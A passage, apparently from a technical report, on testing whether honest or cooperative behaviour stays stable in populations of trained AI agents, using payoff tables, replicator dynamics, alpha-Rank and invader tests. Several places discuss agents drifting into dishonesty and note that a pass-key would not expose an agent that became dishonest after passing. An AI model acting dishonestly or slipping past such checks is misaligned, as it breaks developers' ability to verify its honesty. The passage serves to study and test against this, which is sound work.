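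A developer can supply a signal that is hard to copy, such as a cryptographic key issued only to agents that have passed a test. The key would keep out imitators that had not passed, but it would not expose an agent that passed, kept its key and became dishonest in later training.

### How to test a trained population

Real agents rarely come with a payoff formula, so a developer who has applied these measures has to find out by experiment whether they worked. The following procedure tests both stability and reachability:

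1. Let the available policies play one another and their own copies, and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Freeze the population, train new agents to earn as much as possible against it, and add them to the table.
3. Simulate selection on the table from many starting mixtures.
4. Change all the agents together by a small amount, then check whether selection favours moving back or moving further away.
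5. Resume training under the conditions that the agents will face later, and see whether their behaviour lasts.

The table is the basis of *empirical game-theoretic analysis*. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald trace this method to studies of markets and auctions around 2000 (*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, 2024). Analysts choose a limited set of strategies, estimate their payoffs by simulation and then analyse the resulting game. If all players have the same role, only the number using each strategy matters, so a game with three players and three strategies has 10 combinations to simulate instead of 27. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) builds such a table for pricing strategies, averaging the payoffs of each pairing over many initial states.

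Estimated payoffs can produce equilibria that don't exist in the real game. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games and looked for approximate equilibria. With 100 samples per combination, they found many false equilibria, which steadily disappeared as they increased the samples to 1,000.

Near an unreachable ESS, the important differences can be very small. In the original dishonesty game, when residents are at 0.1, the best mutant leads them by only 0.0025. One formula that Wellman and colleagues give for the number of matches needed per combination is

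c² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²)

where c is the range of possible scores, n is the number of payoffs in the table, ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Suppose individual scores are noisy within a range of 4 points. For a table with three levels of dishonesty and a 5% chance of failure, detecting that lead would take about 30 million matches per combination. With residents at 0.3, the best mutant's lead is nine times larger and about 370,000 matches are enough. A developer can therefore save a great deal of computing by testing larger shifts, at the risk of overshooting a small basin of attraction.

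Such guarantees are conservative. In a small auction example with 20 samples per combination, the guaranteed accuracy was only about 5.63 points, but players could gain just 0.01 by deviating from the estimated equilibrium in the true game. Wellman and colleagues also describe a more practical check, randomly resampling the recorded payoffs many times to see how much the conclusion changes.

For the third step, analysts often run the replicator equation on the table. Wellman and colleagues recommend using many starting points, since a single run may cycle or find only one of several equilibria. If 100 random starts all reach cooperation, probably no more than about 3% of such starts would fail. But the starts should resemble the populations that training produces. In the ten-round game, 94% of uniformly drawn mixtures of tit-for-tat and defection lead to tit-for-tat, but a population with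 1% tit-for-tat and 99% defection does not.

### What alpha-Rank measures

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, use the same kind of table to rank agents by how long evolution would keep them. Their method assumes very rare mutation, as many of the earlier models do. In a population of m agents, a mutant whose payoff exceeds the residents' by Δ takes over with probability

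(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

where α is the strength of selection. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is 1/m. From these probabilities, the method calculates what share of the time the population spends at each strategy in the long run, and ranks the strategies by those shares. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend increasing α until the ranking stops changing.

This method handles strategies that beat one another in a cycle. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied it to Go, chess, poker and simulated football. Among 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero saved during training, one saved 86.4% of the way through ranked fifth, above several later versions.

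However, the single-population version of α-Rank is unsuitable for testing cooperation. It calculates Δ only from the match between mutant and resident, leaving out what each strategy earns against its own copies. In the ten-round game, a defector earns 3 against tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat earns −1, so Δ is 4 in the defector's favour. With α = 0.1 and 50 agents, a lone defector takes over a tit-for-tat population with a probability of 33%, while a lone tit-for-tat agent takes over a population of defectors about once in a billion attempts. The method therefore ranks defection first, even though tit-for-tat agents earn 20 each when they play one another. This omission doesn't matter in zero-sum games such as chess, where a strategy breaks even against itself on average.

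The more general version gives each player a separate population. A mutant defector facing a tit-for-tat population earns 3 while the rest of its own population earns 20, so it fails to spread. With the same settings, both populations play tit-for-tat almost all the time. A developer should therefore check which version the software uses before trusting its ranking. Both versions consider only rare mutants, so neither can show what happens when many players change strategy together.

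### Invaders, shared shifts and further training

A ready-made set of opponents is a weak test of stability. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured how badly each of 43 programs could lose over 1,000 rounds. The programs lost by an average of 316 points to their toughest opponents among the 43, and by 420 to the best of eight new opponents trained against each program. On average, the first loss was about 75% of the second, and for some programs it was only about half.

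Outside zero-sum games, the test has to compare the invader's total payoff with what residents earn from one another, as with league exploiters. A developer should also replay the best invader's matches with fresh randomness. Lanctot and colleagues measured a loss of about 9 points for a player that chose uniformly at random, even though no opponent can exploit such a player. They suggest that the measured loss may come from picking the highest of many noisy results.

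An invader that only ties with the residents may still spread by chance and let in a third strategy, as unconditional cooperators let in defectors. The developer can check for this by training further invaders against mixtures of the residents and the tied strategy.

For the test of shared shifts, suppose every agent in the dishonesty game moves to 0.05. The developer then scores single agents at 0.04 and 0.06 against them:

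| Advantage over residents at 0.05 | Mutant at 0.04 | Mutant at 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −0.0006 | +0.0004 |
| Penalty of 0.2u | +0.0014 | −0.0016 |

The signs reverse when the penalty is in place, so the shift would correct itself. Adding random noise to a neural network's weights may leave its honesty unchanged, because the network can shift in many directions. Briefly fine-tuning all the agents on dishonest examples is a more direct test.

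Resumed training then shows whether the actual updates behave as expected from the payoffs, provided it runs long enough. With the penalty of 0.9uv, a population that slips to 0.01 is still below 0.03 after 20 steps, which might look stable, but it reaches the maximum 75 steps later. The test should also leave out any penalties or matching used in training that will be absent in deployment.

Passing all these tests does not prove that a strategy is an ESS. Wellman and colleagues point out that adding strategies to a game can increase the most that a player could gain by deviating, but never reduce it. Each failed invader rules out only one threat. Van Cleve describes the same distinction in genetics, where a population can be stable among its existing genes and a new one can still invade. One successful invader is enough to show that a strategy isn't an ESS, but proving that it is one requires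 an argument about every possible mutant. That argument takes one line in the dishonesty game, where a mutant earns −u² among fully honest agents, who earn 0, but nobody has such a formula for a population of neural networks.
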